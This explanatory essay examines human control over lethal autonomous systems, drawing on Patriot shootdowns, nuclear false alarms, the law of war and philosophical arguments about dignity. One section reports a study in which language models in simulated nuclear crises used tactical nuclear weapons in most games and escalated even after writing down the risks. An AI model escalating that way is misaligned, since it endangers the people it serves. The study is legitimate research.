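# Human judgement in life-or-death decisions by autonomous systems

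## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once switched on, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some of those actions can kill people or save them. Guns on warships fire at incoming missiles, implanted defibrillators shock hearts out of lethal rhythms, and driverless cars brake, or fail to brake, for pedestrians. People who worry about such machines are usually told that a human stays "in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop runs from sensor to controller to motor and back, and an engineer can include a person in it. In life-or-death decisions, the phrase now covers very different arrangements, from a soldier who must approve every shot to a technician who watches a screen and could in principle press a stop button.

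### One crew, three positions

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, in service since the 1980s, can run with different levels of human control. Its radar detects an object in the sky, its computer classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and then either an operator or the system decides whether to launch an interceptor. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains that a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

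*Losing Humanity* (2012), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, uses the usual terms for human involvement in a weapon's use of force. With a human in the loop, a weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

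Having a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop matters most when the person does nothing, which is likely when there are only seconds to decide. Suppose the Patriot's screen shows a ballistic missile and the operator, unsure or distracted, does not act. In the loop, no interceptor is launched, and if the missile is real it lands. On the loop, the system launches anyway, and if the missile is not real the interceptor may hit something else. Out of the loop, the operator's doubt makes no difference. The engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a nearly out-of-the-loop American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley writes that once Safeguard had a green light, the computer mostly took over.

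*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists response times from open sources, including some manufacturers' brochures, and the figures for several short-range systems fall between four and six seconds. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a naval gun that automatically runs the whole sequence from detection to destruction, responds in five to six seconds. The British Rapier missile, which needs an operator to engage the target, responds in six. These figures come from different sources and may not measure quite the same interval, but they suggest that a short deadline does not by itself rule out keeping a human in the loop. It does limit how much thinking that person can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has proposed a default minimum of five seconds for human review of lethal decisions, with an exemption for intercepting incoming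 missiles and shells because physics determines the time available.

A crew's role in the loop can also change without the crew noticing, and someone may then give an order that causes a launch without knowing that it will. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar). Commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby, which meant that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. They left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot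 it in the moment. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and struck a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

For this reason, Human Rights Watch calls a weapon "fully autonomous" if its human supervisor has such a limited role that the person is effectively out of the loop. Hawley similarly says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. Official definitions differ from these. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive used "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, and governments still dispute the legal definition.

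### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes human involvement more precisely than the idea of a loop does. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A car that sounds a warning when someone steps into the road automates the first two stages and leaves the other two to the driver, while a car that brakes by itself automates all four.

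Discussions of keeping a human in the loop mostly concern the last two stages, deciding what to do and doing it. In both the automatic and semi-automatic modes of the Patriot missile system, the radar gathers data and the computer classifies what the radar detects. By the time an operator in semi-automatic mode sees a symbol for a hostile missile, the system has already detected an object and identified it as a threat. That classification largely determines the response, although the operator still controls whether to fire. People can add information the radar lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, but Hawley says they need the time and expertise to use it.

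In 1996, a human error and a machine error combined to destroy a US Navy A-6E aircraft. The aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*, which carried a Phalanx, an American rapid-fire gun for last-ditch defence against missiles. The gun locked onto the aircraft instead of the target, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the danger zone. According to the review board's findings, which Watts and Bode reproduce, the gun was under manual control, so a human was in the loop and approved the shot. Because both the officer's timing and the gun's lock were wrong, it is hard to say how much blame falls on the machine.

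In automatic mode, the Phalanx completes all four stages without a human. Its search radar detects a threat at ten miles, and the software assigns it a priority. A second radar locks on at five miles. At about two miles the gun opens fire, continues until it has stopped the threat, and then turns to the next one. A missile travelling at the speed of sound takes roughly forty seconds to fly from ten miles to two, and another ten to reach the ship. An officer could use those forty seconds, but mainly to judge an assessment that the radar and software have already produced.

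Some evidence supports leaving the last stage to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors under manual control than under either level of automation, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The study concludes that pilots should keep the final release on grounds of performance alone. Tracking error and response time measure a pilot's precision and alertness, but a precise, alert pilot can still fire at a target that the computer has misidentified, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

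Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is misleading partly because of its metaphor. Someone kept "in the loop" at work receives information without being expected to act on it, whereas the purpose of a control loop is to produce action. When a supplier advertises a human in the loop, a buyer may therefore assume that the person can control the system when she can only observe it. Wilson and colleagues would replace the label with questions about what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention has any effect.

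### Control before use and after it

Decisions made years earlier largely determined what the Patriot crews could do in 2003. Safeguard's logic suited nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works lower down, among clutter and friendly traffic, and Hawley and his colleagues found its algorithms "brittle" there, unable to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a human to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results and later cut both the training and the experience level of its crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, and a technical specialist on the later inquiry told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

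People control a system before use when they design it, test it, train its operators and limit where, when and against what it may act. A cardiologist does this by programming the heart rate at which a defibrillator intervenes, and a company does it by confining its driverless cars to certain streets. Human Rights Watch wants states to review new weapons from the earliest stages of development, citing the duty to do so in Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and argues that fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for oversight, so certification should come before the contract. Patriot's history supports this claim for its algorithms, but the rules for using them changed considerably after fielding, getting worse before they improved.

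The later changes are an example of human control after a system's use. An Army board investigated and recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved and that the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army added checks to the chain of command and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

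### False alarms and misses

That last decision removed the danger of a false alarm, which is acting when one should not have, as the Patriots did twice. But it increased the risk of a miss, which is failing to act when one should have, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask the Air Force first. No more ballistic missiles came after that. A human veto can likewise stop a false alarm, but it can also turn a correct launch into a miss, which is a wrongful override.

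Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real threat, *M* the deaths from a miss and *F* the deaths from a false alarm. If the interceptor works and only deaths count, firing is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). In a hypothetical case where the missile would kill 50 people and a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, the threshold is 2/52, or about 4 per cent. By this rule, a defender should fire even at objects that are very probably harmless. The least reliable part of the calculation is *p*, which in the F-18 case came from a track of a missile that did not exist.

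| System | Who decides | Time | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that hunts for radars | People choose the area and type of target; the weapon picks the target | Often hours of search | It kills people at the wrong site | The radar survives and may guide fire at friendly aircraft |
| Missile defence | The crew, or the machine with a crew veto | Seconds | Wasted interceptors, or a friendly aircraft | The missile hits a ship, base or town |
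| Implanted defibrillator | The device, within limits that a doctor sets | Seconds to detect and shock | A painful and occasionally dangerous shock | Death within minutes |
| Driverless car | The car | Often under a second or two | Needless braking, perhaps a rear-end crash | It hits a pedestrian |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | The computer picks the manoeuvre; the pilot usually flies it | Roughly 15 to 35 seconds | An unneeded climb or dive, with possible injuries | A mid-air collision |
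| Diagnostic AI | A doctor, on the software's advice | Minutes for a stroke, days or weeks for many cancers | Needless tests or treatment | Late treatment or none |

The consequences of errors vary as much within a row as between rows. Watts and Bode note that in March 2018 an Israeli Iron Dome battery, which defends against rockets and shells, fired three salvos in response to heavy machine-gun fire in the Gaza Strip. Such errors mostly waste interceptors, but Patriot's false alarms killed people. They made up two of its eleven engagements in the 2003 invasion, a share that is hard to interpret because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and did not fire on.

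### Two kinds of reason for human judgement

One reason to keep a person in these decisions is to prevent wrongful deaths. This is the main concern of Human Rights Watch, which argued in a 2012 report that a robot cannot read a frightened civilian's intentions as a soldier can. It later added that nobody can program or train a weapon for every situation, and that such weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones. These are empirical claims. If a machine wrongly killed fewer people without a supervisor than with one, the same concern for civilians would be a reason not to have the supervisor.

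The other reason would still hold given that result. A post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, looking back at the early campaign against "killer robots", lists both the complaint that robots can't discriminate and the question of a "human right to be killed only by other humans". A machine that discriminated perfectly would resolve the complaint but still violate the right, if such a right exists.

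Some arguments contain both reasons. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Wilson and colleagues cite, raises problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility for "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be its real controllers. Compliance with the laws of war is largely about preventing wrongful deaths. Dignity is largely a separate concern, and responsibility is partly about prevention and partly about justice. Human Rights Watch objects that if nobody can fairly answer for a robot's unlawful killing, the law will fail to deter the next one and the victims will get no justice for this one. Better machines might address the worry about deterrence by making unlawful killings rarer, but they would do nothing for the people whom a machine had already wronged.

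## What can a person judge that a machine may miss?

Those who want human judgement because it prevents wrongful deaths argue mostly that machines will eventually meet situations their designers did not foresee. A machine will then apply its instructions anyway, while a person may notice that something is wrong and hold back. Scharre (2016) makes this argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts that a machine may do better than people under normal conditions, but worries about what it does outside them. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not shown how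 crossing it would affect the software.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The usual example of a person who noticed is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow that night. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that his centre had to validate warnings from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system the Soviet Union had recently added to give its leadership about 30 minutes to decide what to do. Ground radars left perhaps 15 minutes, because they could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes Petrov as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and adds that Oko had entered service before it was fully ready.

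Tensions were already high when the alarm came. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had drifted into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017). Soviet leaders also feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Shortly after midnight on the 26th, a siren went off in the bunker and a red screen showed the word "launch". Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he just sat there for a few seconds. The computer reported one missile from the United States, then four more.

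Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. Mainly, he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radars can't have reassured him much at first, because they would not have detected real missiles until some minutes after launch. By most accounts he told his superiors that the alarm was false, though Forden and colleagues write only that he took no action.

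Forden and colleagues also worked out what probably set off the alarm. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and was viewing the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce stray sunlight. Close to the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up, and high clouds over Montana could reflect sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The reflected light would have looked much like the hot gas from a rocket, and each new cloud that caught the light would have counted as another launch. Forden and colleagues admit that this explanation is a guess, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision a year later to assign another satellite to watch the same fields from a different direction.

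A designer could have written some of Petrov's reasoning into the software, for instance by requiring radar to confirm a launch before the alarm counted. His belief about how nuclear wars begin is harder to turn into a rule. Such a rule would also have been dangerous, because an enemy who learned of it could open with four missiles aimed at Moscow. Petrov could use the idea once, on a night when he had other reasons to doubt the alarm.

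### How much one good night proves

People tell Petrov's story because it ended well, so it is weak support for a general rule. It isn't clear that he prevented a war. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, and its leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. There were also at least three layers of command above the centre that ran the satellites. His decision was no less sensible for this, since he could not know what those above him would do.

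A worse problem with drawing lessons from nuclear alarms is that every one so far has been false. An officer who ignored every warning for forty years would have a perfect record. We therefore can't tell from Petrov's success whether people are good at spotting false alarms or merely reluctant to believe that a nuclear attack has begun. In other settings, people have gone wrong by reasoning as he did, from outside information that the equipment lacked. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack in 1941, American radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft, and the officer on duty told them not to worry about it because he knew that a flight of US bombers was due.

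The American false alarms of June 1980 reflect less well on the people involved. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents, which disagree on some details. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The officers there also had a direct feed from the warning satellites and radars, and it showed no attack. The duty controller still sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines about two minutes after the first reading.

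At 2.28 NORAD, the command that analysed the data from all the sensors, reported that none had detected anything. Displays in Nebraska still showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and those at the Pentagon showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. By 2.49 staff at every command post reportedly believed that the data were false, yet the Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior commanders. Two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The cause was a 47-cent chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD. Three days later the fault returned, and Strategic Air Command had its crews start their engines again.

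Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". That is a little harsh on the officers, who disbelieved the display and took only reversible steps. But they kept following a checklist that had no instructions for equipment nobody trusted. Petrov and the Americans both had evidence from outside the faulty system, but the Americans had no procedure that let them act on it. Podvig suspects that an AI-generated screen would have made things harder, because calling NORAD wouldn't resolve the doubt if NORAD didn't know how the screen worked either.

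### What the law of war asks of an attacker

Nuclear alarms are rare, but soldiers often have to interpret unusual situations, and the law of war requires them to. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off an attack on learning that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

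The law also forbids attacking an enemy soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that machines misread signs of surrender and injury. A man lying beside his rifle may be badly hurt, or he may be waiting to shoot. A classifier that looks for a uniform and a weapon would give the same answer for a soldier before and after he was wounded. Surrender is also hard to recognise, because soldiers do it in many ways, sometimes while still holding a weapon, and some have faked it.

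The three duties require different abilities. Distinction depends largely on perception, helped by guesses about what people intend. Proportionality requires comparing civilian lives with military gain, and no instrument measures both. Precaution requires someone, or something, to keep checking after the attack has begun. Scharre gives an example from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, an American F-15E crew launched a bomb at coordinates where they expected to find a Serbian radar, and guided it using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

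This is a better example than Petrov's in one respect, because others could check the judgement afterwards on the tape. But it also ended well, and the wrong coordinates had come from the crew's own operations centre. The crew caught the error because they had a camera and a way to steer, and were willing to waste an expensive weapon.

Scharre has also described a case in which following the law would not have been enough. When he was a soldier, he and his team encountered a little girl who was scouting their position for enemy fighters, and they did not shoot her. He believes that a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired. *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, from Stanford News, reports that he asked how anyone could build a robot that recognises when a lawful act would still be wrong. The law permits attacks on people who take a direct part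 in hostilities but does not require them, so a designer could program the robot never to fire at young children. But the designer would have to think of that rule, and every other rule like it, beforehand.

### The same mistake everywhere

Militaries buy machines in large numbers, and identical machines share flaws that can make them fail together, which engineers call correlated failure. Scharre calls people "idiosyncratic" by contrast. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same one at the same moment.

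Flaws shared between weapons matter even if machines make no more errors than people. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 weapons, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, so the fleet averages one wrongful attack a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than ten in a day is about one in a hundred million. If all the weapons share one flaw and always fail together, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 1,000 attack wrong targets. For *n* weapons that each err with probability *q*, and whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* between any two weapons, the variance of the number of errors is *nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With *ρ* at only 0.1, the standard deviation in this fleet rises from about 1 to about 10, while the average stays the same. During a crisis, a government can apologise for one mistaken strike, but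 a thousand on the same day would look as if the government had ordered them.

The damage also depends on how long a faulty weapon can keep operating. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars and could use the same seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has picked, so if it errs, the crew can stop firing more. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area by itself for over two and a half hours, and those already in the air may be impossible to recall. A drone that did the same job with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews did not prevent the errors, but they were able to halt the system. Scharre thinks an unsupervised Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft, because the misidentification behind the Tornado's loss was likely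 to recur.

Human variety has limits, because people who share training, doctrine and a display will often err together, as the American command posts did in 1980 and Patriot crews did after years of being taught to trust the system. A thousand officers who each approve whatever the same software recommends provide hardly more variety than the software alone. The benefit Scharre describes depends on people checking in their own way, with at least some information of their own.

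Machines of different makes can also fail together by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Analysts still dispute the cause, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too fast. Scharre points out that nobody can call such a halt in a war.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

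Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a test of the argument from surprise because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including much about wars and how they start, rather than from a list of situations and responses. Early results were discouraging. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

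*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer and richer experiment at King's College London. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model had to assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved them one to three steps up this scale, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

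At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two cases, both through simulated accidents) |

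GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most with circumstances. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence of what a machine may miss. They often described the danger correctly and then went ahead. In one game, Claude wrote in its self-assessment that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it moved to a strategic nuclear threat. Gemini considered in its analysis that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2 struck. Better perception alone would not have solved the problem in these games, because the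 models had already written down the relevant information and it did not change their decisions. The officers of June 1980 had some of the same difficulty.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real crises. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show that people under the same rules would have held back. The rules also favoured aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction required both sides to choose all-out war on the same turn, so a lone strike could count as a victory. A player that never conceded anything may therefore have been playing sensibly under those rules. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and that newer models may behave differently. He considers whether the models lack the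 fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but he also allows that the human taboo on nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because the crises on record all ended without nuclear use.

Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models decide on a nuclear launch, and several governments have made political commitments to keep that decision with people. He is more concerned about models that advise on targets or assess how far an enemy will escalate. For that use, GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is probably the most worrying result, because a ministry that tested the model only in scenarios without a deadline would have judged it cautious.

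### If machines learn to read context

Much of the argument from surprise concerns what machines do badly now, and they may get better. Scharre accepts this, and writes that more intelligent systems are one possible cure for brittleness. His favourite model for weapons is a chess team of a person and a program, which plays better than either alone. But in very fast games the person already adds nothing and may introduce errors, and Scharre expects this to become true of slower games too, however long the players have. Payne's models were reckless, but they kept track of an opponent's reputation, allowed for accidents and recognised when two frightened sides were provoking each other. A current language model could probably produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, if only because its training data includes accounts of him.

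With enough progress, machines could stop misreading wounded soldiers, and they might become able to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Both claims can be tested. However good the machines became, failures would still be correlated, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but its copies still make them together. Armed forces that all bought the best model would therefore concentrate their risk. Using several independently built systems would help, unless they had learned the same blind spots from the same data.

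It would also remain hard to confirm that the progress was real. Engineers can test a system only in situations they have thought of, and the argument was about situations they had not foreseen. Scharre adds that as systems grow more sophisticated, they handle a wider range of conditions but become harder to predict, even for trained operators. He cites a 2015 experiment on image classifiers that generally performed as well as people. They labelled pictures that looked like static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, but an enemy will look for the remaining mistakes and has no reason to report them.

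Engineers can check whether a machine identified a tank correctly by looking at the tank, but they can check its proportionality judgements, such as how many civilian lives destroying a bridge was worth, only against what other people would have said. A machine might learn to match the judgement of experienced commanders and apply it more consistently than they do. Scharre thinks that the person's role as a "moral agent" may be far harder to automate than guiding a weapon, but that is a claim about what machines can do, and it could turn out to be wrong. Anyone who thinks that a person must make these judgements even when a machine's answers are just as good needs a reason other than preventing errors, such as dignity or responsibility.

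## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide who dies?

Some critics of autonomous weapons think it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, however much the machines improve. One is Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that no measured level of performance would justify letting a machine replace a person in decisions about someone's human rights.

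Refusing to let machines decide who dies could mean accepting more wrongful deaths. Suppose a commander has good grounds for attacking a fortified town. If she sends soldiers, she expects them to kill ten civilians wrongly, through panic, mistaken identity or worse. If she sends machines that pick their own targets, she expects them to kill six. The military gain and the losses on her own side are the same either way, and her estimates are as good as such estimates can be. Someone who cares only about preventing wrongful deaths would send the machines. Anyone who would send the soldiers has to explain what justifies four more expected wrongful deaths.

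### Dignity

The argument from dignity runs as follows.

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless whoever decides on the killing can grasp what that person's life is worth.
2. A machine cannot grasp what a life is worth.
3. Therefore it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, however few mistakes it makes.

Few people dispute the claim about machines, at least for now. Human Rights Watch bases it on machines not being alive, and adds that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death.

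The dispute is mostly about whether a killer must understand the value of a life. Heyns believes that a human being somewhere must make the decision and bear the burden of each death, even in war. He points out that societies already keep grave decisions for people. Machines help to call the lines in sport, but they do not decide court cases, and legal systems around the world avoid trying people in their absence. Asaro describes due process as people's right to question a rule, and how it is applied in their own case, before someone who can understand the question. He also reads the law of war as imposing a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, which a machine would not fulfil even if it reached the correct answer.

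The comparison with courts fits war poorly, because a pilot who bombs a barracks does not first hear from the soldiers asleep inside, as a court hears from a defendant. Requiring a hearing would forbid most warfare. The comparison fits policing better, since a suspect does have a claim to be heard. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, quotes Heyns as calling the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

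In *Robots and respect* (2016), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow looks for a basis for objecting to machines deciding who dies that fits war. He takes it from Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, should express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who shoots an enemy because he is a combatant can meet this standard. She has recognised that something about him makes him liable to attack, and that he would otherwise have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects him, Sparrow writes, there is a fundamental sense in which nobody decides whether he lives or dies.

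Sparrow then raises the main objection himself, which is that his argument works only if the machine does the killing. If the machine is a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and she may be able to respect people she can't identify. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. If people who use these weapons can show enough respect, so can people who launch autonomous ones.

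Sparrow admits that the comparison may also leave people more uneasy about missiles and mines. Heyns writes that landmines were banned partly because machines lack morality and mortality. But hardly anyone wants to ban artillery, even though a gunner who shells a wood gives no thought to the particular people in it.

Sparrow might answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill. He defines such a weapon as one complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why. That complexity could break the link between what the officer intends and who dies. A machine might attack one man and pass over another by a standard the officer never considered, whereas a shell kills whoever is near it. This seems to be the real difference from artillery, but it does not obviously count against the machine, since the shell would have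 killed both men.

If the machine is only a tool, Sparrow still has a weaker argument, based on what an army expresses by using it. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering but is still a war crime, because it expresses contempt for the dead. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and takes it to show that most people think such a death treats a human being like vermin. But the hostility may also reflect an expectation that the robots would go wrong. And if the insult depends on convention, it could disappear as people got used to the weapons, which makes it an odd basis for calling them wrong in themselves. Sparrow replies that the duty to respect an enemy is more fundamental than the conventions that define what respect requires, and that chemical weapons, too, came to be seen as evil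 in themselves only after a period of argument. He concedes that this is a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons would like, but he thinks it can support a ban.

Other writers doubt that dignity should carry so much weight. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey finds the concept ambiguous and notes that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone. One critic she cites, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in a way that other weapons do not. People under bombardment have reason to care about the danger and the terror, and both can be just as great when a person has chosen the targets. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* takes a middle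 position. It calls Asaro's view "Prohibitionism" and leaves open whether these weapons could, under some conditions, meet a basic standard of respect.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only some machines. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) accept dignity as one ground for human control, but regard defences that react to incoming projectiles as hardly problematic because they perform a few fixed actions in places with little risk to civilians. A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile has not decided that a person should die, though firing at a crewed aircraft would be different.

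### The right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because machines follow rules and nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. Sparrow holds a similar view. He describes moral philosophers' systems as sketches of intuitions that nobody yet fully understands. He argues that a programmer might write rules that separate murder from other killings, but that those rules would not capture why murder is a great evil.

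The commander's choice is a problem for this argument. We would expect a machine that could not judge morally to commit more wrongful killings than a soldier, but the commander's machines commit fewer. Its defenders can reply only that the machines get better results without judging, which does not explain why moral judgement matters. The argument's premise about rules is also out of date, because many systems now learn from examples instead.

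In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University and Oxford, argues that moral properties such as innocence do not reduce to physical ones, so a machine can respond only to physical stand-ins for them. For example, it might be instructed to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light-blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. Miller argues that learning does not solve this problem, because a system that learns to spare more innocent people has become better at following its stand-ins without learning anything about innocence.

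Miller adds that there is probably no robust correlation, even a statistical one, between moral properties and anything a machine can detect. That goes too far, because soldiers also rely on signs such as raised hands and a dropped rifle to recognise surrender, so those signs must carry some information. His claim that a machine can aim at a goal without caring about it is more plausible. In Payne's simulated crises, language models correctly described the danger of escalation and then escalated, so a machine can evidently produce a reason without acting on it, as people also do.

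The other argument by Purves and his colleagues is more useful here, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

1. Whoever kills in war should do so for the right reasons, such as that the target is a combatant who threatens others.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Therefore a killing by a machine lacks something that a killing by a good soldier has, even if the machine and the soldier would kill exactly the same people.

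To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins the army because a war lets him kill people he hates without going to prison. Even if he obeys every rule, most people would rather not send him if someone else could go. They also consider a soldier who feels nothing about killing, which is closer to the case of a machine.

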